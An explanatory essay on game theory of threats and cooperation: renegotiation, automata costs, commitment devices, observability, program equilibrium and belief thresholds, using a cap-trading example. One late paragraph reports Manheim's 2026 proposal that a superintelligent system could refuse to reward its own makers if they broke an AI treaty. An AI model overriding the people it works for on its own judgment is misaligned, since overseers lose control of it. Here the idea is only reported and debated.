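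The penance meets the condition easily, because Rose can get at most 1 while Bill keeps his cap, and Bill gets 4 if she sends hers. The condition is harder to meet in some other games. Suppose two firms share a monopoly's profit, and each would punish the other for taking more than its share. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any split that gave both of them some profit. In Farrell and Maskin's examples, renegotiation rules out splits that leave one firm with less than a ninth of the profit if the firms choose quantities, or less than about a third if they choose prices.

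In one variant of stone-paper-scissors, a player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or tie. Two players who took turns winning could average 1/2 each, whereas random play gives them 1/3. If they can renegotiate, they can't average more than 1/3, however patient they are, because whatever a player does to earn a good payoff while punishing, the offender has a reply that earns at least as much.

One weakness of the definition is that two players who always defect, whatever happens, also meet it, because their equilibrium contains no better position for them to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stronger version, which also rules out an equilibrium if both players would prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof one. The penance passes this test when the traders are patient, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

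The players may also find it harder to agree on a fresh start. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original rules. If the victim agrees to skip the punishment, the partner could cheat again and then invoke those rules to escape any penalty. Fear of this can keep the punishment in place even though both players would gain from an honest reconciliation.

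*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) offers some evidence from simulations of bodies that decide by consensus, where any member can veto a proposal. Two members take turns proposing. A proposal of size x gives the proposer x and costs the other member x, while vetoing it costs the other member 0.5. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, a member will accept demands of up to 0.9 if the penalty for a veto is that both members make only empty proposals from then on.

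But a proposer who has to make empty proposals could ask for 0.5 instead. The other member would accept, since they would lose just as much by vetoing and the future is the same either way. The punishment is then not even subgame perfect, because the proposer gains by abandoning it unilaterally. If the rules allow only the original demand or an empty proposal, the threat becomes credible again. The member facing punishment would veto the full 0.9, so the proposer has no profitable offer.

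Van Elteren and Kleshnina then trained pairs of simple learning programs on a version with two sizes of proposal and a chance of recovering from punishment. There, the punishment they study is credible only when the chance of another round is between about 0.22 and 0.34. Above that range, giving way is more attractive than punishing because the relationship may be restored. When they put trained pairs into a dispute, the most common change was that a program stopped vetoing large demands during punishment. This happened in only 6.1 per cent of the records, so most programs did not learn to give way. The result concerns programs rather than people, but it shows how a higher chance of future rounds can make a threat less credible as well as more credible.

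### The cost of keeping an unused punishment

If grim trigger works, Bill never has to use his punishment, so he may be tempted to stop maintaining it. Rubinstein (1986) analysed this temptation in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by having each player choose a simple machine to play the game. Each machine has internal states, a move for each state, and a rule for changing state in response to the other player's move.

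A machine that plays grim trigger needs two states, "open" for cooperating and "closed" for defecting. The other side's first defection moves it from "open" to "closed" for good. When two of these machines play each other, both keep cooperating, so neither ever enters "closed". If every state costs something to maintain, Bill can save that cost by deleting "closed". His machine then cooperates unconditionally and gets the same payoff against Rose's machine as before. Rose can do the same. But once Bill's machine cooperates unconditionally, Rose's best reply is to defect every month.

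In Rubinstein's model, players prefer machines with fewer states, but only when choosing between machines with equal payoffs. This preference is enough to break the equilibrium, and it breaks tit for tat for the same reason. He compares this to the way institutions and human abilities decay when nobody uses them regularly. A threat can survive only if the player also needs the punishing state for something else.

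*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) extended the analysis to players who weigh payoffs against the number of states in their automaton, and found that this strongly restricts the form an equilibrium can take. Muhammad and Joseph measure payoffs by the long-run average, without discounting, and subtract a fixed amount for each state in every round. They use one of Rubinstein and Abreu's results to calculate how large that amount can be before cooperation becomes impossible.

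Cooperation can survive if the players use the punishment at the start. Suppose Bill and Rose each have a machine that defects in the first month by keeping the cap. The machine moves to a cooperative state only if the other side also keeps theirs that month, and it stays there while the other side cooperates. Any departure sends it back to the beginning.

Rose now needs both of her states. If she deletes the defecting one and always sends her cap, Bill's machine never receives the password. It keeps his cap every month, and she gets 0. If she always keeps her cap, Bill's machine alternates between defecting and cooperating, so she gets 1 and 4 in turn, an average of 2.5. With a cost of λ per state per month, the two-state machine is at least as good as always defecting if

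3 − 2λ ≥ 2.5 − λ,

which means that λ can be at most 0.5. A longer password makes cheating less profitable but requires more states. For a password of N months, the highest cost at which cooperation survives is

[N(R − P) − (T − R)]/[N(N + 1)].

In the cap trade this is 1/2 for one month, 1/2 for two months and 5/12 for three. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other design does better than the best password, so the limit for the cap trade is half a point per state per month. That is a quarter of the 2 points a month that cooperation adds to each trader's payoff. The opening defection does not lower a long-run average, but it would be a loss to traders who discount the future.

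The strength of the argument depends on the kind of threat. A person can remember an intention to retaliate with almost no effort, and Rubinstein himself calls counting states a naive measure of complexity. A cost of keeping the threat ready is more realistic for an organisation that has to fund and staff its means of retaliation. The result also depends on which features of a machine count towards its complexity. According to Muhammad and Joseph, players defected in every round when Banks and Sundaram also counted the rules for moving between states.

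Even with the password, the traders never expect to use the defecting state after the first month, so each would then like to switch to a machine without it. Rubinstein therefore also considered a stricter standard, "semi-perfect equilibrium", under which neither player would want to change machines at any point in the game. Steady cooperation fails this standard at any positive cost.

By taking turns, Bill and Rose can keep a punishment that neither has a reason to discard. Suppose Bill sends his cap in odd months and Rose sends hers in even months, so each averages 2 points a month. A machine in its "keep" state stays there until the other trader sends a cap, so the state is both a normal part of the trade and the punishment for missing a turn. Both traders use both of their states every two months, and neither can drop one without changing the trade. Muhammad and Joseph's formula shows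 that this arrangement also survives when each state lowers a trader's payoff by up to half a point. Taking turns gives Bill and Rose a third less than full cooperation would. To get the full 3 points a month with a password, they would have to be unable to change their machines once the trade had begun.

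## Binding oneself, and being seen to be bound

Bill can make a threat believable by ensuring in advance that he will want to carry it out. If Rose cheats in March and δ is 0.9, ending the trade is worth 10 to him and a fresh start is worth 30, so she can expect him to forgive her. But suppose he promised in January to pay a neighbour 25 if he ever resumed trading with someone who had cheated him. Forgiving Rose is then worth only 5 to him, so he would rather end the trade. If Rose knows about the promise, she does better not to cheat.

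Schelling built his essay on bargaining around moves of this kind. In one of his examples, a buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. He would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller sees the bet and cannot undo it, he has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

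Skill and good sense can be a handicap here. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder would expect a calm man to think better of it. A sophisticated negotiator has the same difficulty, because the other side knows he can recognise when a concession is in his interest and so expects him to make it. A truly obstinate negotiator doesn't need a bet to convince the other side that he won't concede.

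### The devices and their weak points

Bill could stake his reputation on carrying out his threat. If he trades with ten other people who would hear that he had forgiven Rose, he might lose more by forgiving her than her trade is worth. Similarly, Schelling argues that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a road accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company will face many more claims and has to protect its reputation. Even if only Rose is watching, Bill can punish her first offence to influence what she expects of him later.

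Bill's reputation is at stake only if people can see both what he threatened and what he did. Secret negotiations remove the pressure to follow through, and vague wording weakens it. If Bill says he will stop trading with anyone who acts in bad faith, he can avoid carrying out the threat by deciding afterwards that Rose was merely careless. Rose can foresee this, so the threat is weaker from the start.

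Bill can give up his own power to concede by delegating the decision to an agent. In the house example, a company's directors might authorise their agent to pay up to $16,000 and then not meet again for several months. The agent cannot offer more, and the seller has nobody else to ask. The directors could also choose an agent whose pay depends on carrying out a threat and who loses nothing by doing so. Union leaders can bind themselves in a similar way by stirring up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less than they had demanded. Delegation fails if the other side can reach someone who is still free to concede. The union leaders may also be unable to call off a strike that neither they nor the management wanted.

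Contracts like Bill's promise to his neighbour make backing down expensive, but the parties can often cancel them. The neighbour collects nothing while Bill refuses to trade, so she would probably accept a small payment to release him. Bill and Rose would each gain 20 from a fresh start, so they could easily afford it. Schelling suggests making such a release expensive to arrange, for instance by betting with many people. Bill could also contract with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

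A shop that publishes a price-matching guarantee in effect makes a contract with many people. If a rival undercuts it, every customer can claim the lower price, and the shop cannot ask them all to release it from the promise. The rival can therefore foresee that a price cut would win few customers. The guarantee won't deter the rival if the rival gives discounts in secret or the small print excludes the cheaper offer. When it works, customers may be worse off, since neither shop has much reason to lower its prices.

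Automatic systems leave nobody with a decision to make. A bank manager cannot open a vault with a time lock, whatever a robber threatens, and Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Bill could arrange for a postal service to cancel the trade permanently in the first month that no parcel came from Rose. But the service would also cancel the trade if her parcel got lost, and Bill could not stop it. If he kept a way to override the system, Rose would have to guess whether he would use it.

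Anger can commit a person to retaliating even if he has made no arrangements to bind himself. Schelling observes that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept harm to himself, but that people who really are vengeful can do this most easily. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in 1987, and Robert Frank, in 1988, developed the idea that emotions can make threats and promises believable. An angry person retaliates because he wants to, even when he would be better off letting the offence go. Frank added that the outward signs of emotion are hard to fake, which helps other people recognise who would retaliate. But anger is unreliable, because it may fade before the time comes to act or flare up over something the other side never meant as an offence.

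Schelling also recommends dividing a large threat into small ones. If a government threatens to end all its aid to a country that misuses some of it, the recipient may not believe the threat, because carrying it out would obviously hurt both sides. A donor that makes a small cut for each small misuse can show early, with little harm to itself, that it will carry out its threats. Under grim trigger, the only penalty is the largest one, so Bill could not show Rose that he would impose it without ending the trade.

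### Seeing the commitment in time

Bill gains nothing from a commitment that Rose cannot see before she acts, like Schelling's driver on the dark road. Rose must also be able to tell when she is being punished. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. Schelling reports that the scheme "suffered from implausibility".

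Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that, in theory, the first mover loses the advantage of commitment if there is any chance, however slight, that the second mover will misread the first mover's choice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this result with a similar game. In the table below, the leader moves first, and the leader's payoff is listed first in each cell. The table gives the moves descriptive names, but the participants chose between "left" and "right".

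| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader commits** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, she yields when he commits, because she gets 2.40 by yielding and 0.80 by standing firm. When he holds back, she stands firm, because that gets her 4.80 rather than 3.20. The leader therefore commits, since he gets 4.80 by committing and 3.20 by holding back.

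Now suppose the follower gets the wrong signal 1 per cent of the time. If she is certain that the leader will commit, she will treat any sign that he held back as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can hold back and get 6.40 instead of 4.80, so her certainty was unjustified. If players do not randomise, in the only equilibrium left he holds back and she stands firm whatever signal she receives. The outcome would be the same if she could not see his move at all.

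Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. Huck and Müller's game with 1 per cent error has another equilibrium, in which the leader commits 99 per cent of the time. The follower always yields when she sees a commitment. When she sees none, it is equally likely that he held back or that the signal was wrong, so she is willing to randomise. She yields in about 49 per cent of those cases, which is low enough to remove the leader's incentive to hold back. As the chance of error shrinks, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation.

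Huck and Müller ran the game with 120 economics students, who met a new opponent in each of five rounds. With perfect signals, 15 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 14 in the last. With 1 per cent error, the number rose from 13 to 19. With 10 per cent error, only 7 committed in the first round, but 14 did in the last. Noise therefore discouraged commitment among beginners, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but the effect faded with experience. The slight decline under perfect signals seems to have had another cause, since the experimenters thought some of those students had become bored.

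A little noise therefore need not ruin a commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show more generally, in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, that for almost any set of payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game with perfect observation is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with slight noise. But that outcome may not be the one the committing player wanted.

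The follower's cost of observing the leader's move may be a more serious problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could observe the move. A follower who is sure what the leader did will not pay to check, and the leader, knowing this, may as well do something else. Bill would be wise to send Rose a copy of his contract instead of leaving it in an office where she would have to pay to inspect it.

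### Grim trigger without an announcement

The political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments show how grim trigger does when nobody knows about it in advance. In 1979 he invited researchers to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. James Friedman, whose theorem made grim trigger well known, entered it, and it competed under his name. Tit for tat won, and "Friedman" came seventh of 14 entries (Axelrod 2000, *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*). In a second tournament it came 52nd of 62, last among the 39 programs that Axelrod calls "nice" because they are never the first to defect.

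The scores from the first tournament show where it lost ground. Each match lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table, the source of these figures.

| Opponents | Grim trigger | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| The eight nice programs, including itself (total) | 4,790 | 4,790 |
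| Graaskamp's program | 307 | 597 |
| Downing's program | 207 | 597 |
| The five other programs, including a random one (total) | 1,798 | 1,584 |

Grim trigger did better than tit for tat against the five other programs. It scored 598 against the random program, for instance, because it kept defecting while its opponent cooperated half the time. But it scored 680 points fewer than tit for tat in total against the programs of Graaskamp and Downing. Both programs could settle into cooperation with a forgiving opponent after defecting, whereas grim trigger never resumed cooperating. Its score of 207 against Downing's program is close to what it would have got from 200 rounds of mutual defection.

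A strategy's exact rank depends on the tournament's rules and on which other strategies enter. Rapoport and colleagues used the same scores to simulate a two-stage tournament for every way of dividing the programs into three groups of five. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments and grim trigger won 4.9 per cent. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and most programs finished within three places of their original rank, so luck does not explain grim trigger's poor result in that tournament. Grim trigger did better in a tournament of 19 strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012, coming tenth by average score, according to *Overview of past Tournaments* in the documentation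 for the Axelrod-Python software library.

Axelrod attributes the failure partly to Friedman's program having no way to announce its threat, so an opponent that defected as a test triggered permanent punishment. The tournaments are good evidence against keeping a grim trigger secret, but they provide much less evidence about one that the other side knows of. Experimenters have studied that case by pairing people with a grim-trigger robot.

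### Players who can read each other's programs

Visibility is greatest when each player can read the exact instructions the other will follow. Suppose Bill and Rose will trade only once, and each submits a computer program that receives the other's program as input and makes the choice. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

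The simplest cooperative program hands over the cap if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise keeps the cap. If Bill submits this program, Rose gets 3 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting anything else. They cooperate in a single exchange, with no future trade to protect, so δ no longer matters. The punishment is part of the program, which Rose can read before she chooses her own.

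This arrangement is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. To avoid this problem, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that respond to what the other program would do, regardless of how it is written. Their "FairBot" cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

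It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to wait for each other forever. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles the matter. Let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Löb's theorem says:

If a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can also prove A.

FairBot's rule satisfies the condition, because FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will. The system can therefore prove A, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. A practical version can limit the length of the proofs it searches, if the limit is high enough. Neither player gains by switching to a program that defects against FairBot, because FairBot would then defect too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that two FairBots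 are in equilibrium.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 in the cap trade when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their "PrudentBot" cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators.

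People and governments usually cannot publish their decision rules in this form, and even if they did, a reader would have to trust that the published program was the one that would run. Perfect visibility also doesn't guarantee a fair bargain. Barasz and colleagues cite folk theorems that also apply to players who can read each other's programs, and under these theorems a great many outcomes can be equilibria, including very unequal ones.

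### Extortion and incompatible demands

The main objection to all these devices is that an extortionist can use them just as well. Suppose Bill binds himself to send his cap only in odd months, and keeps the threat that protected him from being cheated, which is to stop for good if Rose ever fails to send hers. With δ at 0.9, accepting is worth about 15.8 to Rose and refusing is worth 10, so if she cannot undo his commitment, her best response is to accept. Bill then gets about 34.7, compared with 30 from a fair trade.

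Extortion succeeds only if the victim gives in. In Stewart and Plotkin's tournament of 19 strategies, one designed to take more than its share ranked second by number of opponents outscored but 18th by average score. Its opponents were programs following fixed rules, and most could not learn to give in.

Rose could also bind herself first. If she has committed to sending her cap only in even months, her demand and Bill's are incompatible, and the trade collapses in the first month. Schelling illustrates the danger with an imaginary society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If the two sides can talk face to face, whoever speaks first wins. If they bargain by letter, the buyer may sign a final offer of $16,000 while the seller's final demand for $19,000 is already in the post. Neither can back down, so they lose a sale both wanted.

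The possibility of such a deadlock gives each side a reason not to commit itself. Once deadlocked, both sides would like to get out, but they may disagree about how, because whichever side backs down suffers for it. A side that wants the other to give way can make this easier by offering an excuse, such as an argument that the concession is consistent with the original demand.

Potential victims have defences too, most of which have to be in place before the threat. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone he can't find, but being unreachable doesn't help once he has committed himself to the threat. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted. Negotiators can refuse to discuss anything outside an agreed agenda, so that talks about tariffs on cheese and cars can't be used to make threats about other goods.

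### Refusing to give in

Some writers on decision theory at LessWrong argue that Rose can remove the motive for extortion by adopting the right policy. Bill makes his lopsided demand only because he expects her to accept it, and he would lose by making it if he could foresee her refusal. Once he has committed himself, giving in looks sensible, since 15.8 is more than 10, but people who are known to give in attract more demands. On this view, Rose should refuse any threat that others would make only because she would yield to it.

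Refusing every time is costly if Bill commits himself anyway. A milder policy is to give in sometimes, but not often enough to make the demand profitable. In the long run Bill averages 3.5 a month if Rose accepts the lopsided trade, 3 from a fair one and 1 if the trade collapses. If she accepts with probability p, he can expect

3.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2.5p.

This is less than 3 as long as p is below 0.8. Rose could therefore accept almost 80 per cent of the time and still leave Bill worse off than if he had traded fairly. She would average nearly 1.4 a month, compared with 1 if she always refused. But for this to work, Bill has to know her policy, and they need similar ideas of what is fair. If each sincerely thinks the other is asking too much, they will sometimes turn down trades that would have benefited both.

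A deeper difficulty with the argument is that Bill can reason the same way. Rose wants a policy of refusing whatever he does, so that he learns not to threaten her, while Bill wants a policy of threatening whatever she does, so that she learns to give in. Better reasoning does not obviously favour either of them, and the argument's proponents have no agreed formal theory that implies threats would disappear.

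It is also hard to tell which threats Rose should refuse. One common test is whether the threatener would want to carry out the threat even if it influenced nobody. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent can let the flat to someone who will pay, so the tenant would be foolish to doubt his threat. Bill passes the test if he stops sending caps to someone who sends none back. He fails it if he rejects a fresh start worth 30 for a punishment that leaves him with 10, because he would do that only for its effect on Rose's earlier choice. Yet he may be protecting a fair trade. Prison sentences also cost the state money, and deterrence is one of their main purposes.

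The test therefore classifies threats by the threatener's incentives, but whether a threat is deterrence or extortion depends on what each side was entitled to beforehand. Commitment devices make threats even harder to classify. If Bill has staked his reputation on the threat or signed a contract to carry it out, doing so will be in his interest when the time comes, just as eviction is in the landlord's. To tell the two cases apart, Rose would have to know why Bill acquired that incentive.

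Some 2026 proposals for restraint in AI development would use an advance agreement to settle what each side is entitled to. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a public agreement that anyone who breaks a treaty on advanced AI should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligent system that the violator had built would enforce this. If it had learned of the agreement and shared the values behind it, it could refuse to reward its makers. This delegates enforcement to an agent that does not yet exist, and it would not deter developers who were confident that their system would obey only them. Manheim replies that building a system with no regard for such commitments would be self-defeating, because its makers could not trust it either. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance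 (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses the need for visibility with limits on development that outsiders could verify and audit. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Since that threat would come before any agreement, the Chinese government might well regard it as extortion, even if the terms were fair.

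## How sure must each side be of the other?

Even if Bill is bound to carry out his threat, Rose cannot be sure that he will cooperate. He might always defect, in which case she gets nothing for the cap she posts in January. The patience threshold of 1/3 leaves out this risk because it was calculated as if she were certain of his strategy.

### The least belief at which cooperating pays

Suppose Rose thinks that Bill follows grim trigger with probability p and always defects with probability 1 − p, and that she will follow one of the same two strategies. On the normalised scale, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 a month and mutual defection 0, her total payoffs are:

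| | Bill follows grim trigger | Bill always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose follows grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −l |
| **Rose always defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

If Bill follows grim trigger, Rose gains 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) by cooperating, which equals δ/(1 − δ) − g. If he always defects, cooperating costs her l. She pays this only once, because she defects too from the second month on. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

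p × [δ/(1 − δ) − g] ≥ (1 − p) × l.

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)l / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l)].

In the cap trade, g and l are both 0.5, so the right side simplifies to (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| Discount factor δ | Least probability of grim trigger at which Rose should cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At a δ of 0.9, Rose would gain 17 times as much from a lasting trade as she would lose by sending one cap to a defector. She should take the risk even if only one trader in 18 follows grim trigger. At 0.4, the future counts for so little that she has to be three-quarters sure her partner follows it.

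The loss from being cheated, l, can greatly affect how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. In the laboratory game with g at 1 and l at 8, a player with a δ of 0.75 should cooperate only if the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 80 per cent. If l were 1, 33 per cent would be enough, even though the patience threshold is 1/2 in both games.

The same calculation works if Bill might follow tit for tat. Against either this or grim trigger, Rose gets R every month if she always cooperates, and T once and then P every month if she always defects. So p can stand for the chance that he follows one or the other. But p combines two beliefs: that Bill will start by cooperating, and that he will stop if she cheats. By showing that he is ready to retaliate, he may convince her of the second without convincing her of the first, because a trader who always defects is also ready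 to withhold his caps.

### Even odds

If Rose knows nothing about Bill, she might treat the two strategies as equally likely. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy "risk dominant" if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either of two strategies. Setting p to 1/2 in the condition above gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + l, or

δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

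In the cap trade, this risk-dominance threshold is 1/2 and the patience threshold is 1/3. When δ is between the two, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the other is as likely to cooperate as not does better by keeping the cap. With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.4, such a player, Rose, can expect a total of 2.83 if she sends her first cap and 3.17 if she keeps it. Bill's reasoning is the same, so both keep their caps, even though each would get 5 from a lasting trade.

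Even odds are only a convention for representing ignorance, and Rose may have better information. But theory also supports taking the threshold seriously, because small doubts can grow when each player has to think about what the other is thinking.

### When neither knows how patient the other is

Rose might doubt Bill because she doesn't know how much he values future trade. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) studies this problem in a game with the same payoffs as the cap trade. Each player knows their own discount factor but has only beliefs about the other's, and each either follows grim trigger or always defects.

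One might expect all players with a δ of at least 1/3 to cooperate. This fails because a patient player who thinks the other is probably impatient would do better to defect. Maor and Solan find that a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Everyone who cooperates has a δ of at least 1/3.
- Everyone who cooperates thinks that the other player will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2δ), where δ is their own discount factor.
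- Everyone who defects thinks that this probability is no higher than their own value of (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The second condition is the same belief threshold, now applied to a partner who is making the same calculation. Suppose Bill and Rose both have a δ of 0.5, so each needs at least even odds that the other will cooperate. Bill knows that Rose is patient, but he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she takes him for an impatient trader. If she does, she will keep her cap. He therefore puts her chance of cooperating at no more than 40 per cent and keeps his cap, even though he knows they are both patient enough. He could also worry about what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on without end. The three conditions cover this chain of beliefs because each player only has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate.

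In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's δ is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, whatever the other's is. A player with a δ of 1/4 never cooperates. If everyone else does, each player has a 2/3 chance of meeting a cooperator. This is enough for players with a δ of 1/2, who need at least 1/2, and for those with a δ of 3/4, who need at least 1/6. But the same players and payoffs also allow a second equilibrium, in which only players with a δ of 3/4 cooperate. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then 1/3, which is still enough for them but too low for the moderately patient players with a δ of 1/2, who therefore defect.

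Wrong beliefs can make even the most patient players defect. In another example, a player with a δ of 3/4 is certain that the other's is 1/4, and a player with a δ of 1/2 is certain that the other's is also 1/2. Only the players with a δ of 1/2 can cooperate. Two players with a δ of 3/4 would gain the most from cooperating, but both defect because each wrongly believes the other is too impatient to cooperate.

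These results apply to players who cooperate from the first round or not at all. Maor and Solan also give an example in which players cannot cooperate from the first round but can after briefly signalling to each other. So when players are unsure of each other, other strategies sometimes allow more cooperation than grim trigger.

### How a rare temptation can spread

Rose might also have a temporary reason to cheat that Bill cannot see clearly. In *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, Chassang and Takahashi (2009) asked which cooperative equilibria survive when such reasons arise very rarely. Here is one of their examples, retold with caps. Each month, a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random. If it is 100, Rose has an overwhelming reason to keep her cap, such as a collector offering a fortune for it. Otherwise, the payoffs are the usual ones. Rose sees the number. Bill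 sees either the true number or the one below it, with equal probability.

If Bill sees 99, the true number is equally likely to be 99 or 100, so there is at least an even chance that Rose will keep her cap. If he needs better than even odds that she won't, he keeps his. If the true number is 99, Rose has no special reason to cheat, but there is an even chance that Bill has seen 99 and will keep his cap, so she keeps hers. This makes 98 unsafe for Bill, then for Rose, and so on down to 1. A temptation that arises in one month out of a hundred therefore ends cooperation in every month, as would one that arose in one month out of a million.

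The chain never starts if each player is willing to cooperate given an even chance that the other will. Chassang and Takahashi prove that grim trigger is robust to rare temptations of this kind if δ is above the risk-dominance threshold, and not robust if δ is below it. In the cap trade, that threshold is δ = 1/2.

They also show that players can do better with a different punishment. They distinguish a "predatory" motive for defecting, to exploit a partner who cooperates, from a "preemptive" one, to avoid being exploited by a partner who defects. Grim trigger makes the predatory motive as weak as possible, but it strengthens the preemptive one. If Bill defects while Rose cooperates, she is punished for his defection, because she loses her cap that month and the trade forever after.

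A selective punishment falls only on the latest offender and compensates the victim. The one-month penance, in which the offender sends a cap and gets nothing back, is one example. In Chassang and Takahashi's version, the traders defect forever if both defect when they were supposed to cooperate. The next table shows Rose's total payoff in the cap trade at a δ of 0.4, assuming everyone follows the rules after the first month.

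| Rule and Rose's first move | Bill sends his cap | Bill keeps his cap |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, Rose sends hers | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Grim trigger, Rose keeps hers | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| Penance, Rose sends hers | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| Penance, Rose keeps hers | 4.80 | 1.67 |

Under grim trigger, Rose should send her cap only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that Bill will send his. Under the penance, she does better to send it whatever he does, because if he cheats her in January, he owes her a cap in February. Selective punishment is therefore robust in the cap trade at any δ above 1/3. In other games, Chassang and Takahashi's version requires δ/(1 − δ) to exceed both g and l, while grim trigger requires it to exceed their sum.

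But the penance protects Rose only if Bill carries it out. Chassang and Takahashi mainly study temptations that arise independently each month, so a trader who cheats in January is willing to make amends in February. A trader who always defects would never make amends. If Bill might be such a trader, the penance is slightly worse than grim trigger at a δ of 0.4. Rose should then send her first cap only if she is at least 83 per cent sure that Bill follows the rules, because the milder punishment means she loses less by keeping her cap at first and making up for it later. Which punishment works better depends on whether she is worried that Bill might lapse or that he always defects.

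When each side doubts the other, a change in payoffs that would otherwise make cooperation easier to sustain can make it less robust. Chassang and Takahashi consider two firms in a joint venture, each of which could divert effort to a side project. If the firms come to depend more on each other, each gains less by diverting effort, so g falls and the patience threshold falls with it. But a firm that keeps cooperating loses more when its partner diverts effort, so l rises. If l rises by more than g falls, grim trigger becomes less robust.

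### A few people who never cooperate

Doubts about other people are harder to settle in a large group whose members keep meeting new partners. The equivalent of grim trigger in such a group is contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, show that neither contagion nor any other strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous group if an unpredictable number of members never cooperate, even if the others are patient. Anyone can pretend to be a habitual defector, and the only deterrent is the harm that one more defector does to cooperation across the group. One more makes almost no difference when the number of defectors varies widely.

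Smaller groups are less likely to include such people. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of being one, the best group size is on the order of a hundred. Larger groups can cooperate if members can recognise one another and share blacklists, because they can then punish each defector individually.

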